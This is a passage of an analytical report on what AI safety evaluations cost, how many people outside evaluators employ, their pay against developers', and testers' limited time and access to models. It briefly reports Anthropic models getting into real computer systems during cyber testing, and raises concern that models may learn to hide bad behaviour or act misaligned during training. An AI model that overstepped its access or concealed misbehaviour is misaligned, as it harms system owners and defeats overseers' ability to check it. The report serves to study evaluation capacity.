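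Ndzomga tried something similar with agents, keeping only the tasks completed in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. If p is the chance that an agent succeeds, the information a task gives about the agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a task with even odds, but under 0.05 for one that 95% of agents complete. Dropping the very easy and very hard tasks therefore loses little information about which agent is better.

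The method removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, which makes a test 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper if all tasks cost the same. The saving is so much smaller partly because agent tests have few tasks. Cutting a 50-task benchmark by a factor of 100 would leave half a task. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a selection of tasks that works with one scaffold may not work with another. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only four tasks fell in the 30% to 70% band, too few for the method to work.

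Even this modest saving may not be available for safety testing. The reduced tests preserved rankings well but were much worse at predicting an agent's actual score. With the best selection methods, they explained 90% of the variation in scores when the researcher held out one agent at a time, and 54% when he split the agents at random. A ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two agents, but a developer that has promised extra safeguards for agents above a certain level of ability needs the score.

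The filter also removes tasks that no earlier agent could do, which is where a new and dangerous ability would first show up. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark at major jumps in capability. Since people test frontier models largely to catch such jumps, they would often have to pay for the full benchmark.

### Repeats

Most published costs are for a single attempt at each task. In an evaluation of 50 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so one run of each model can't reliably distinguish two models that differ by 10 points.

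Repeating the test also shows whether a model succeeds consistently. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark from which TAU-bench Airline comes, an agent's success rate can fall from 60% on one attempt to 25% if it has to succeed on all eight attempts. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the rate for all eight would be below 2%, so the agent must be reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which a single run can't reveal.

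Eight attempts at every HAL task would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Eight attempts on PaperBench would cost $76,000 for one agent. An evaluator that combined eight attempts with Ndzomga's filter would still pay 2.4 to 4.5 times the original price.

### A worked example

The running cost of an evaluation can be small compared with everything else, as it is for the hardest cyber range at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers measure hacking ability. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that this one imitates a company's network and has no deliberately planted way in. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the institute's report gives a median cost of $168 per run for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million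 tokens, which works out at $2.30 per million.

The institute ran the model 12 times (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). At the median price, 12 runs cost about $2,000. Experts spent five months building the range, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

The rest of the table is based on the assumptions that four specialists built the range, that two others each spent 20 days attempting it for comparison, that reviewing each transcript took two days, and that a specialist costs $1,000 a day.

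| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the test | 12 runs × 73.1 million tokens × $2.30 per million | $2,000 |
| Expert review | 12 transcripts × 2 days × $1,000 | $24,000 |
| Human comparison | 2 people × 20 days × $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Task design | 4 people × 105 days × $1,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | | $486,000 |

Running the model makes up 0.4% of the total cost, and that share stays small under different assumptions. For example, if one person had built the range alone, the total would be $171,000 and the share about 1%.

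Testing the next model would cost only $26,000, because the range and the human results already exist. The whole project would cost an average of $72,000 per model if the range were used for ten models, but $256,000 per model if it became too easy after two.

### What new tests cost to build

Tests quickly become too easy. Many frontier models now score so highly on routine security tests that the results no longer distinguish them, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Cisco, which makes networking equipment, built its own benchmark in July because it had no better way to measure its new security models. The UK institute has built a series of harder ranges since April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

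Harder tests can require expensive purchases as well as more labour. Someone asked EquiStamp, the contract evaluator, for a tougher version of a popular security benchmark, in which models would have to find serious software flaws that nobody has published. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. For a test with 20 flaws, that would come to $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, or 12% to 24% of METR's total spending in 2024. A purchased flaw could also suddenly lose its value if somebody else found and published it.

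Canal has an interest in explaining why such work is expensive. One AI company told him that its model could find new flaws by itself. If that is right, finding them may become cheaper, but letting a model search for flaws on the open internet is not a safe way to save money.

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up somebody else's benchmark took up to a person-week before they built shared software that reduced it to hours. At $1,000 a day, that week costs $5,000, more than the most expensive GAIA run. Kapoor and colleagues also paid for a set of TAU-bench runs whose results they had to discard because the scaffold had leaked test data to the agents.

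### Cheaper tokens, longer tests

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. At those rates, a result that costs $2,829 today would cost between $3 and $314 a year from now. He was not sure that prices would keep falling so fast.

There are signs that evaluation costs are still falling. On the British cyber range, the median run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168, or 61% less, with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model also took about a third of the time.

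Evaluators gain less from this than ordinary users do, because they mostly test the newest models on the hardest tasks. A rough comparison between HAL in 2025 and the British range in December 2026 separates the two trends:

| | HAL, average attempt | British cyber range, median run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $16 | $2.30 | 7 times lower |
| Tokens per attempt | 115,000 | 73.1 million | about 640 times higher |
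| Cost per attempt | $1.84 | $168 | 91 times higher |

This comparison shows that longer tasks can more than offset a large fall in token prices. It doesn't measure how much testing costs have risen overall, because the two tests differ in almost every way and the people running them may have counted repeated text differently.

The budget also affects what a test finds. Cottier notes that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better when more money is spent on running them. The British institute says that a bigger budget might have improved its results. A cheap test can therefore understate what a model could do for a determined user with more money.

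Spending too little on evaluation is risky because expensive abilities soon become cheap. Cottier thought that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year, and argued that without it people would have little warning of what was about to become widely available. The warning time has since shrunk. In August the UK institute estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run.

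### Compared with a developer's ordinary usage

Sums that strain outside testers' budgets are small for a developer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, put the AI use of the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices. The figure was just over $600 in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). The table converts the cost of several tests into days of one researcher's AI use.

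| Test | Cost | Researcher-days at $600 | Researcher-days at $2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One median GAIA run | $140 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Twelve runs on the British cyber range | $2,000 | 3 | 0.8 |
| PaperBench, one agent | $9,500 | 16 | 4 |
| All of HAL | $40,000 | 67 | 17 |
| All of HAL, eight attempts at each task | $320,000 | 533 | 133 |

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users, top researchers, ran up costs of as much as $23,000 a day. At that rate, one researcher would spend more than the cost of HAL in two days. These figures use list prices, so they probably overstate OpenAI's own cost.

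This comparison will go out of date quickly. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* gives a growth rate that would raise the median from $600 to $2,400 in two months. After two more months at that rate, HAL would cost about as much as four researcher-days of coding-agent use.

Running standard tests is therefore a trivial expense for a developer, even with many repeats.

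### Who is priced out

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that university groups, AI safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. That is convincing for universities and journalists. At the median cost, a university laboratory with $50,000 a year for computing could run about 60 agents on the seven HAL benchmarks that Ndzomga priced. But it couldn't afford to run even one agent on PaperBench with eight attempts, and a PaperBench study of six models with three attempts each would cost about $170,000.

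The claim is much less convincing for the better-funded institutes. Running all of HAL eight times would take about 0.4% of the UK institute's annual budget and 3% of the American centre's $10 million appropriation. It would have taken 4% of METR's 2024 spending, and METR gets free tokens from developers. These organisations can afford to run nearly any published test, although a developer's usage caps may stop them from running it in time. New tests are harder to afford. One range like the UK institute's, at $486,000, would have used 6% of METR's 2024 spending, and a nonprofit that needed several a year would have to give up a good deal of other work.

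Almost anyone can still afford to run simple tests. In a comment on the same article, the operator of a commercial testing platform said he had checked 11 frontier models for hallucination (invented facts) for under $5 in total. He was advertising his own service, but the price is believable for short questions.

Groups that can't afford long agent tests may find it cheapest to reuse other people's results. Developers, auditors and academics often pay separately to run the same model on the same benchmark, then publish only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition, which published *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, has created a common format for sharing detailed records of these runs. It argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods of shrinking benchmarks combined. That looks too optimistic, since using a result twice saves half the cost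 and Ndzomga's filter can save up to 70%. Shared records also can't help with a model that nobody has tested yet, and developers could train on any tasks and solutions in them.

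## Staff numbers, pay and movement between evaluators and developers

Most of the cost of a new test is specialists' time, so the amount of testing depends heavily on how many specialists the evaluators can hire. Five of the best-known outside organizations that test models together have perhaps 200 to 250 staff, many of whom do work other than testing.

### How many people work for outside evaluators

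METR had 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. By late November, METR's website listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides leaders and policy staff, so the total was probably nearer 40. Automated company profiles are unreliable for such counts. One job site, which copied METR's March 2026 advert *Member of Technical Staff*, lists METR as having five employees.

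UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, its American counterpart. CAISI's budget also suggests a small staff. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year per technical employee, $10 million would pay for 29 people and $15 million for 43, if CAISI spent money on nothing else.

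The table's staff numbers for Epoch AI and Apollo Research are rough estimates based on spending. Epoch AI spent $5 million in 2025, enough for 20 people at $250,000 each or 33 at $150,000. The range for Apollo assumes that it spends $4 million to $8 million a year and that each person costs $200,000.

| Organisation | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| METR | 35 | Press report, August 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 | The institute's own count of technical staff |
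| US centre | 29 to 43 | Fiscal 2026 funding divided by cost per employee |
| Epoch AI | 20 to 33 | 2025 spending divided by assumed cost per employee |
| Apollo Research | 20 to 40 | Assumed spending and cost per employee |
| Total | About 200 to 250 | Counts UK AISI as 100 |

If between half and four-fifths of these people work on evaluation, the five organisations have about 100 to 200 evaluators. That is consistent with the estimate of $85 million a year for outside evaluation, which would pay for about 240 people at $350,000 each if all of it went on staff. FAR.AI, university laboratories and smaller groups would add some more.

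Developers employ far more people than evaluators do. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, according to a passage quoted in a comment on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. Anthropic and DeepMind grew more than threefold, according to the same passage, which gives no totals for them.

OpenAI has probably grown a lot since then. FirstIn, an anonymous job tracker, counted 749 open posts there on 21 August 2026 (*OpenAI hiring trends*, 2026), or 21 times METR's staff that month. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That is probably more than the combined technical staff of all five outside evaluators.

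### Why the best-known count of safety staff doesn't isolate evaluators

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the usual source for the size of the AI safety field, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

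The author listed every known organisation and made what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's FTEs, based on its team page, LinkedIn and published research. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 FTEs, and the non-technical list has 49 organisations with 500.

Readers found that Apart Research was in the technical list twice, with 10 FTEs in one entry and 40 in the other, which made the total 2% to 7% too high. Google DeepMind was listed at 30, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years keep rising when he revises them, and suggested that the current count might be too low by 50% to 100%. The author replied that part of the revision came from a change of method. His new model gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, which makes the early figures too high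 and growth look slower than it was.

Even if it were accurate, this count would not give the number of evaluators, because the author sorted organisations by research topic. The three largest categories are miscellaneous technical research, safety of large language models, and interpretability, which is the study of how models work internally. Each could include both people who test models and people who never do. The count also leaves out developers' employees who work on safety only some of the time, as the author acknowledges. These employees may do a lot of the in-house testing.

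If the figure of 100 to 200 evaluators above is roughly right, the total of 1,100 overstates the outside evaluation workforce at least fivefold. The count of 604 technical FTEs would also overstate it several times over.

In the author's model, technical FTEs grow by 21% a year, so the field takes more than three and a half years to double. If OpenAI took four years to grow from 300 to 3,000 employees, its workforce grew by an average of 78% a year. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling annually, much faster than either workforce is growing.

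### The staff ratio and the money ratio

There are far fewer outside evaluators than developer employees, but the gap in people is much smaller than the gap in money. The table divides 150 evaluators, the midpoint of the estimate, by several possible workforce sizes, of which only the first is a reported number.

| Developers' workforce | Outside evaluators as a share |
|---|---|
| 3,000 (OpenAI, about 2025) | 5% |
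| 10,000 (OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, if they are this large) | 1.5% |
| 20,000 (OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, if they are this large) | 0.75% |

Outside evaluation costs about 0.05% of what OpenAI and Anthropic spend in total. The two companies would need around 290,000 employees for the ratio of outside evaluation staff to company staff to be that low. Under any believable assumption about headcount, the staff ratio is therefore at least ten times the spending ratio. Including Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers would lower both ratios.

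The ratios differ because developers spend so much on computing. OpenAI's third-quarter costs of $23.5 billion come to $94 billion a year. With 10,000 employees, OpenAI would be spending $9.4 million a year per employee, more than METR's whole budget in 2024.

Neither ratio is obviously the right one. The money ratio exaggerates the imbalance if testing is limited mainly by skilled labour, since testing a model doesn't require spending billions on chips. The staff ratio understates the imbalance because a researcher with a large computing budget and thousands of AI agents can do more than one without them. But it also overstates the imbalance by counting developers' lawyers, salespeople and support staff, who don't build models. If a third of a workforce of 10,000 worked on research and engineering, counting only those staff would raise the ratio from 1.5% to 4.5%.

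Counting in-house evaluators could change the comparison as much as counting in-house spending does. If 2% of those 10,000 employees tested models, there would be 200 in-house evaluators, more than the middle estimate for all five outside bodies combined.

### Salaries, shares and pensions

METR's advert offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year. It was mainly for jobs on the team that runs and improves METR's evaluations, which suit software engineers more than research scientists. METR's *Careers* describes base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" and lists matching retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary.

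Paying 25 technical staff the midpoint of that range, $394,000, would cost $9.9 million a year. METR's entire pay bill in 2024 was $4.1 million. Some of the 25 may earn less than the advertised pay, but the comparison suggests METR's spending has grown a great deal since its last public tax return.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that METR's pay is close to the AI companies' but doesn't include shares. OpenAI's pay in shares was $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $10.4 billion a year at that rate. If OpenAI had 10,000 employees, that would average about $1 million each on top of salary, twice the highest salary in METR's advert. OpenAI would need more than 20,000 employees for the average to fall to METR's top salary.

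This average is a rough guide to what an evaluator gives up by turning OpenAI down. The $2.6 billion is an accounting charge, and the shares may end up being worth much more or less than the recorded amount. The shares are also unevenly distributed, and sought-after researchers presumably get far more than the average.

Share offers, which nonprofits can't make, have been especially attractive in 2026. People who join Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies list their shares can own part of any gain, which Google, already worth trillions of dollars, can't easily match (The Next Web, 2026). Fortune (2026) distinguishes the "generational wealth" that a listing might bring from merely being rich.

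A developer's stock market listing could eventually help evaluators recruit, because staff who can sell their shares may feel able to take a lower-paid job. Until then, staff have a strong reason to stay. But those who kept their shares after moving to an evaluator would have a financial interest in the company they assess. METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing such conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest.

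Government pay is much lower. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical posts, puts most offers between £65,000 and £145,000 ($84,500 to $188,500 at $1.30 to the pound).

| UK AISI level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
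| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets the institute pay more than its base salaries, and at level 7, the top level, it makes up almost half of total salary. The institute also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. At level 7 this adds about £21,600, which brings the package to roughly $217,000. Even with the pension, the best-paid technical employee on this scale gets about three-quarters of the lowest salary in METR's advert.

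Part of that difference reflects the gap in pay between London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and a British researcher choosing between UK AISI and a developer's London office would be comparing different figures. The top of UK AISI's pay scale doesn't seem to have risen. An older advert on the job site Jobijoba, apparently for the same institute and online by April 2025, also offered £145,000 at level 7. The base salary has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the only gain is about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

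Pay rules and comparisons with other civil servants probably hold down the institute's salaries more than the size of its budget does. If its technical staff average £105,000, 100 of them cost £10.5 million a year before pensions, about 15% of its £69 million budget. Raising their average to the middle of METR's range would cost roughly another £20 million. The institute could afford this, though with difficulty.

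### Who has moved, and in which direction

The moves that attracted the most attention in 2026 were from developers to evaluators. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reported his departure and that of Google DeepMind's Josh Engels. METR listed Engels among its technical staff by late November.

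Benton (2026) explains his move in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He thinks competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety, and that the public will not support limits on AI while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing. He also wants to show that independent checks are possible. None of these reasons concerns pay. He says many people in developers' safety teams share his fears but feel that their companies are trapped in a race.

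Evaluators have recruited from developers since the first evaluators were set up. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 to found METR. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. UK AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the American centre, led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

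People have also moved from evaluators to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. Her departure followed a change of president, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's pay attracted her.

Politics also explains the American centre's best-documented losses since then. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job within days in April 2026, and Transformer reports that the White House removed him partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, soon resigned, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing another news site, reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. A larger salary budget would not have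 prevented Burns's removal or the planned transfers.

Some moves leave the number of outside evaluators unchanged. Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote Epoch AI's study of final training runs, is now on METR's staff list. Peter Wallich left UK AISI for the Constellation Institute, an American nonprofit that trains and supports AI safety researchers. In an interview for GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he named pay, rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance as obstacles for governments. A pay rise may be as unlikely to keep people who leave over promotion or clearance as those who leave over politics.

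These names don't show whether evaluators gain more people than they lose, because some moves get more publicity than others. A researcher who resigns from a developer because of the danger to humanity gets press coverage and may write an essay about it, but when an engineer leaves an evaluator for twice the pay, the only public record is probably an updated LinkedIn page.

### How to measure a drain

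To measure losses properly, a researcher could save copies of each evaluator's staff page every month and use career histories to find out where people who disappeared went. The basic measure is a yearly rate:

rate of loss to developers = staff who left for a developer ÷ average number of staff during the year

If three of METR's 35 staff left for developers in a year, the rate would be 8.6%. Interpreting that rate would require comparing it with the rates for other groups, such as technical staff at safety nonprofits that don't test models, university researchers with similar skills, and developers' own research teams.

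Developers also lose staff, despite high pay. In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, to Anthropic. Axios reports that Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave the startup Thinking Machines within a year, and that several of Meta's expensive recruits soon left. An evaluator that lost 15% of its researchers in a year might be retaining staff no worse than these richer companies.

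The comparison should cover the total rate of departures as well as where people go. Suppose ten of an institute's 100 technical staff leave in a year, six of them for developers, and similar staff elsewhere in government also leave at a rate of 10%. Developers have changed where leavers go, but there is no sign that they have caused more people to leave. If the similar staff left at a rate of 5%, the evidence that developers had increased departures would be much stronger.

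One year of departures is too little data to estimate a small evaluator's turnover rate precisely. If four of METR's 35 staff left in a year, for any reason, the rate would be 11%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from 3% to 27%. We would need several years of data, or data from several evaluators, to distinguish a real increase in turnover from chance.

Staff pages are also an imperfect record of staff turnover. Monthly copies miss anyone who joins and leaves within the month, and a name may disappear because the page was redesigned. Civil servants on loan return to their old departments when the loan ends, which is not a failure to retain them. A researcher searching career histories carelessly might also count the six METR employees based at Anthropic as having left METR for Anthropic.

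Counting new hires can also overstate how much more work an organization can do. Hiring former contractors in 2026 increased METR's headcount more than it increased the amount of work METR can do.

Departure rates also miss people whom evaluators fail to hire. If a developer outbids METR for a researcher who is finishing a doctorate, METR loses a potential evaluator, but its departure rate doesn't change. This may be the main way developers' high pay hurts evaluators. To measure it, evaluators would have to publish how many job offers they make, how many people decline, and where those people go.

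### Do higher-paying labs drain evaluators?

Developers can use the pay gap to attract evaluators' staff, and METR clearly feels the competition. In *FYI*, its 2025 fundraising post, METR said it needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, because it has to judge increasingly complex arguments about how those companies train and protect their models. It called the pay AI companies were offering "skyrocketing".

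That supports the claim that developers make hiring more expensive. The stronger claim, that developers are draining evaluators of staff, would mean that evaluators are shrinking or losing staff faster than they otherwise would. But METR has been growing, and it attributed its hiring of researchers between March and June 2026, some from leading PhD programmes, to strong interest from candidates and support from donors. UK AISI has built a technical staff of more than 100 on salaries well below METR's.

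Money is only one of the things researchers want. Fortune's writer doubted that money explained the departures of Shazeer, who was already very rich, or Jumper. According to Axios, top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to choose their own approach. Developers can usually offer more computing power and more influence over models, while evaluators can offer independence, public service and the freedom to criticise, which drew Benton.

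On this evidence, developers' pay probably makes it harder for evaluators to hire experienced people and more expensive to keep them. Nobody has shown that it makes evaluators' staff leave at an unusual rate. METR's growth doesn't rule that out, because an organisation can grow even as new graduates replace its most experienced people. A study of departures would need to record seniority, since someone who has designed several major tests may take years to replace.

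### A shortage of people or a shortage of money

In the 2025 post, Barnes named hiring as METR's main constraint and fundraising as a lesser one. In August 2026 she told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of people. She would have liked METR to be many times larger.

Both of Barnes's statements could have been accurate when she made them, since METR's fundraising may have improved in the meantime. The 2025 post was also an appeal for donations, which gave METR a reason to mention money, while a press interview is a chance to attract recruits. Barnes also told Business Insider that a rational society would devote a larger share of its AI investment to governance, safety evaluation and research on risks, so she evidently thinks the field as a whole is underfunded.

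An economist would object that any shortage of people is a shortage at a particular wage. METR can't find enough suitable people at salaries of up to $503,000 without shares, but it might find more at $1 million. If so, "we can raise the money" means only that METR can fund its advertised posts at the advertised salaries, and more money could still buy more testing.

Hiring this way is more expensive than it looks, because an employer that offers newcomers more usually has to raise everyone else's pay as well. If w is the current salary and ε (the elasticity of supply) is the percentage increase in suitable recruits from a 1% increase in pay, then:

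cost of one more person = w × (1 + 1/ε)

At a salary of $400,000 and a labor supply elasticity of 1, the next recruit costs $800,000 a year, half of it in raises for existing staff. With an elasticity of 0.5, the cost is $1.2 million. If the elasticity were 1, METR could double its technical staff from 25 to 50 by doubling everyone's pay, which would raise its annual technical pay bill from $10 million to $40 million.

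The extra $30 million is more than METR will probably spend in total in 2026, and donors might reasonably hesitate to give it. But OpenAI spends that much in under three hours. METR may experience the shortage as a lack of people, but it is partly a lack of money, because society could relieve it for $30 million a year.

The opposing argument is that higher pay moves skilled people between employers faster than it adds new ones to the field. If METR hires a tester from Epoch AI, METR's capacity grows, but the field's total capacity doesn't. Hiring from a developer's safety team makes testing more independent, though the developer may then do less of it in-house. Over a year or two, the elasticity could be close to zero for the whole field even if it is fairly high for METR alone.

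Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff the strict outside audits that some lawmakers want, and that training more may take longer than many expect. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of these skills, told her that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions involved. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on audit standards, thought the problem was serious but not insurmountable. Both were discussing audits, which need more kinds of expertise than running tests does.

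METR researcher Neev Parikh told Business Insider that the shortage keeps METR from studying as many questions as it would like, especially about how models reason internally. He said he would be happy to see the field grow tenfold. That would take about 12 years at 21% a year, the growth rate in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

Long-running job adverts at developers also suggest that skills are scarce, but only weakly, because a company may leave one advert up permanently and hire many people through it. METR has similarly merged its adverts for researchers into one. FirstIn lists a post for a researcher in robustness and safety training at OpenAI that had been open for 3.2 years, and another for an alignment researcher that had been open for two. If a company that pays so much in shares can't fill such jobs, a nonprofit has little hope of doing so by raising salaries.

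OpenAI's own growth is a better guide to how much hiring money makes possible. It became about ten times larger in roughly four years, while its rivals were also expanding quickly. Many of those recruits work in sales, support or general software engineering and could not design a test for dangerous capabilities. But METR is advertising for engineers who can build reliable systems and lead projects, and it encourages people to apply even if their background isn't a perfect fit. There are many more such engineers than experienced evaluators.

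Developers may employ many potential recruits for evaluators. 金融界 reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI labs signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing faster than people can control it. If 5% of them moved to METR, its staff would almost triple. However, few may be willing to move, because they would have to give up any unvested shares.

Painter expects that more company employees would join METR if there were a clear system of regulation, and that the field could then expand very quickly. If he is right, the number of willing recruits depends partly on whether evaluation looks like a secure and influential career. Governments, and donors who commit funding for several years, could make it look more like one without matching developers' pay.

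Some obstacles to hiring have little to do with pay or skills. METR wants its technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, although it can probably sponsor visas. Its selection process can include coding tests, several interviews and a work trial of about two days, which take up the time of staff who would otherwise be running evaluations. An organisation of 35 people would struggle to select and train hundreds of recruits in a year.

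Wallich says the British government's clearance rules can prevent experts who haven't lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. The older advert on Jobijoba required at least two years' residence for its level of clearance. Wallich also thinks that hiring without seeing candidates' names and scoring them in standardised interviews can make unusual technical talent harder to spot. UK AISI has tried a faster approval process for groups of posts, which he counts among the reasons it has recruited strong people.

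These explanations predict different results from a pay rise. If money is the constraint, an evaluator that raised salaries sharply would soon hire more people who pass its usual hiring tests, without an equal loss of staff at other evaluators and developers' safety teams. If skills are the constraint, it would mostly hire from those groups, and pay across the field would rise with little increase in testing. METR could test this on a small scale by offering much higher pay for a few senior posts and recording where the people it hires come from.

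## What testers report about time, access and workload

Evaluators describe other obstacles besides recruitment. In July 2026 testers told Axios that they had less time with each new model than before, that they shared restricted connections to it, and that its abilities were becoming harder to measure. An evaluator can't fix any of these problems just by spending more. Evaluators' reports support part of this account, but they also include cases from 2026 in which developers let outsiders see much more than before.

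### Days instead of weeks

Some of the testers said they now had days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they used to have. Many tests can't be done that quickly. METR's standard time-horizon test, for example, takes at least one to two weeks. An evaluator with five days, however large its budget, has to drop tasks, skip checks or publish after the release.

Testers also often reach an unreleased model through a single API endpoint, a connection that lets software send the model requests. They share it with other testers, and the developer caps its use. If they share it equally:

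days needed = tokens needed × number of testers ÷ daily usage cap

Suppose a test consists of 1,000 runs of 2 million tokens each, and testers share a cap of 1.5 billion tokens a day. One tester working alone would finish in 1.3 days. Four testers running tests of that size at once would each need 5.3 days, so none would finish in a five-day window. Long tasks add to the delay. The median run on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range lasted 15.4 hours, so 12 runs would take nearly eight days if the cap allowed only one at a time.

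Axios gives little evidence that testing windows are shrinking. Its story doesn't identify the testers who complained or the developers involved, or give the number of days testers had. Evaluators could settle the question by publishing the dates their access to each model began and ended, but they don't always do so. METR's summary of its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol lists what OpenAI supplied but not how long METR had.

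The durations METR does give are in weeks. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its announcements, describes two three-week projects in 2026. In one, a METR employee tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In the other, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. Neither project was a test of a new model before release, so presumably no launch date cut them short.

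Some evaluators think the period just before release is the wrong time to test. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or while its developer is testing it. METR made a similar argument in January 2025. If outsiders tested models during training, having little time before release would matter less. But they would need access to unfinished models, which developers guard more closely, and they might still have to repeat some tests on the final version.

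### Access by permission

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to this.

He is probably right about the first two, because the developer sets both the dates and the cap. A law that guaranteed access might lower the cost of benchmarks by sparing evaluators some computing bills, but specialists would still have to design the tasks.

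METR's publication record fits Chan's account. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without any company's involvement. The list includes no reports on models from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access and tokens.

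Testers can't answer some questions even when the developer cooperates. For the June test, OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a second version it called "railfree", a guide to setting up its coding agent Codex, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR concentrated on what the model could do, but it also wanted to know whether further training would make models behave better or only make them better at hiding bad behaviour. METR concluded that a traditional pre-release test can't settle that second question, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

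OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication and could block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Developers can withdraw access altogether. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity testing of its models after some of them got into real computer systems during evaluations, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July and had resumed the testing by 31 August. The pause had a good safety reason, but while it lasted, outside testers could not have done this work even with unlimited money and staff.

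### Where access has grown

Two cases from 2026 are exceptions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. The assessment covered four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. METR combined information from the companies with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges.

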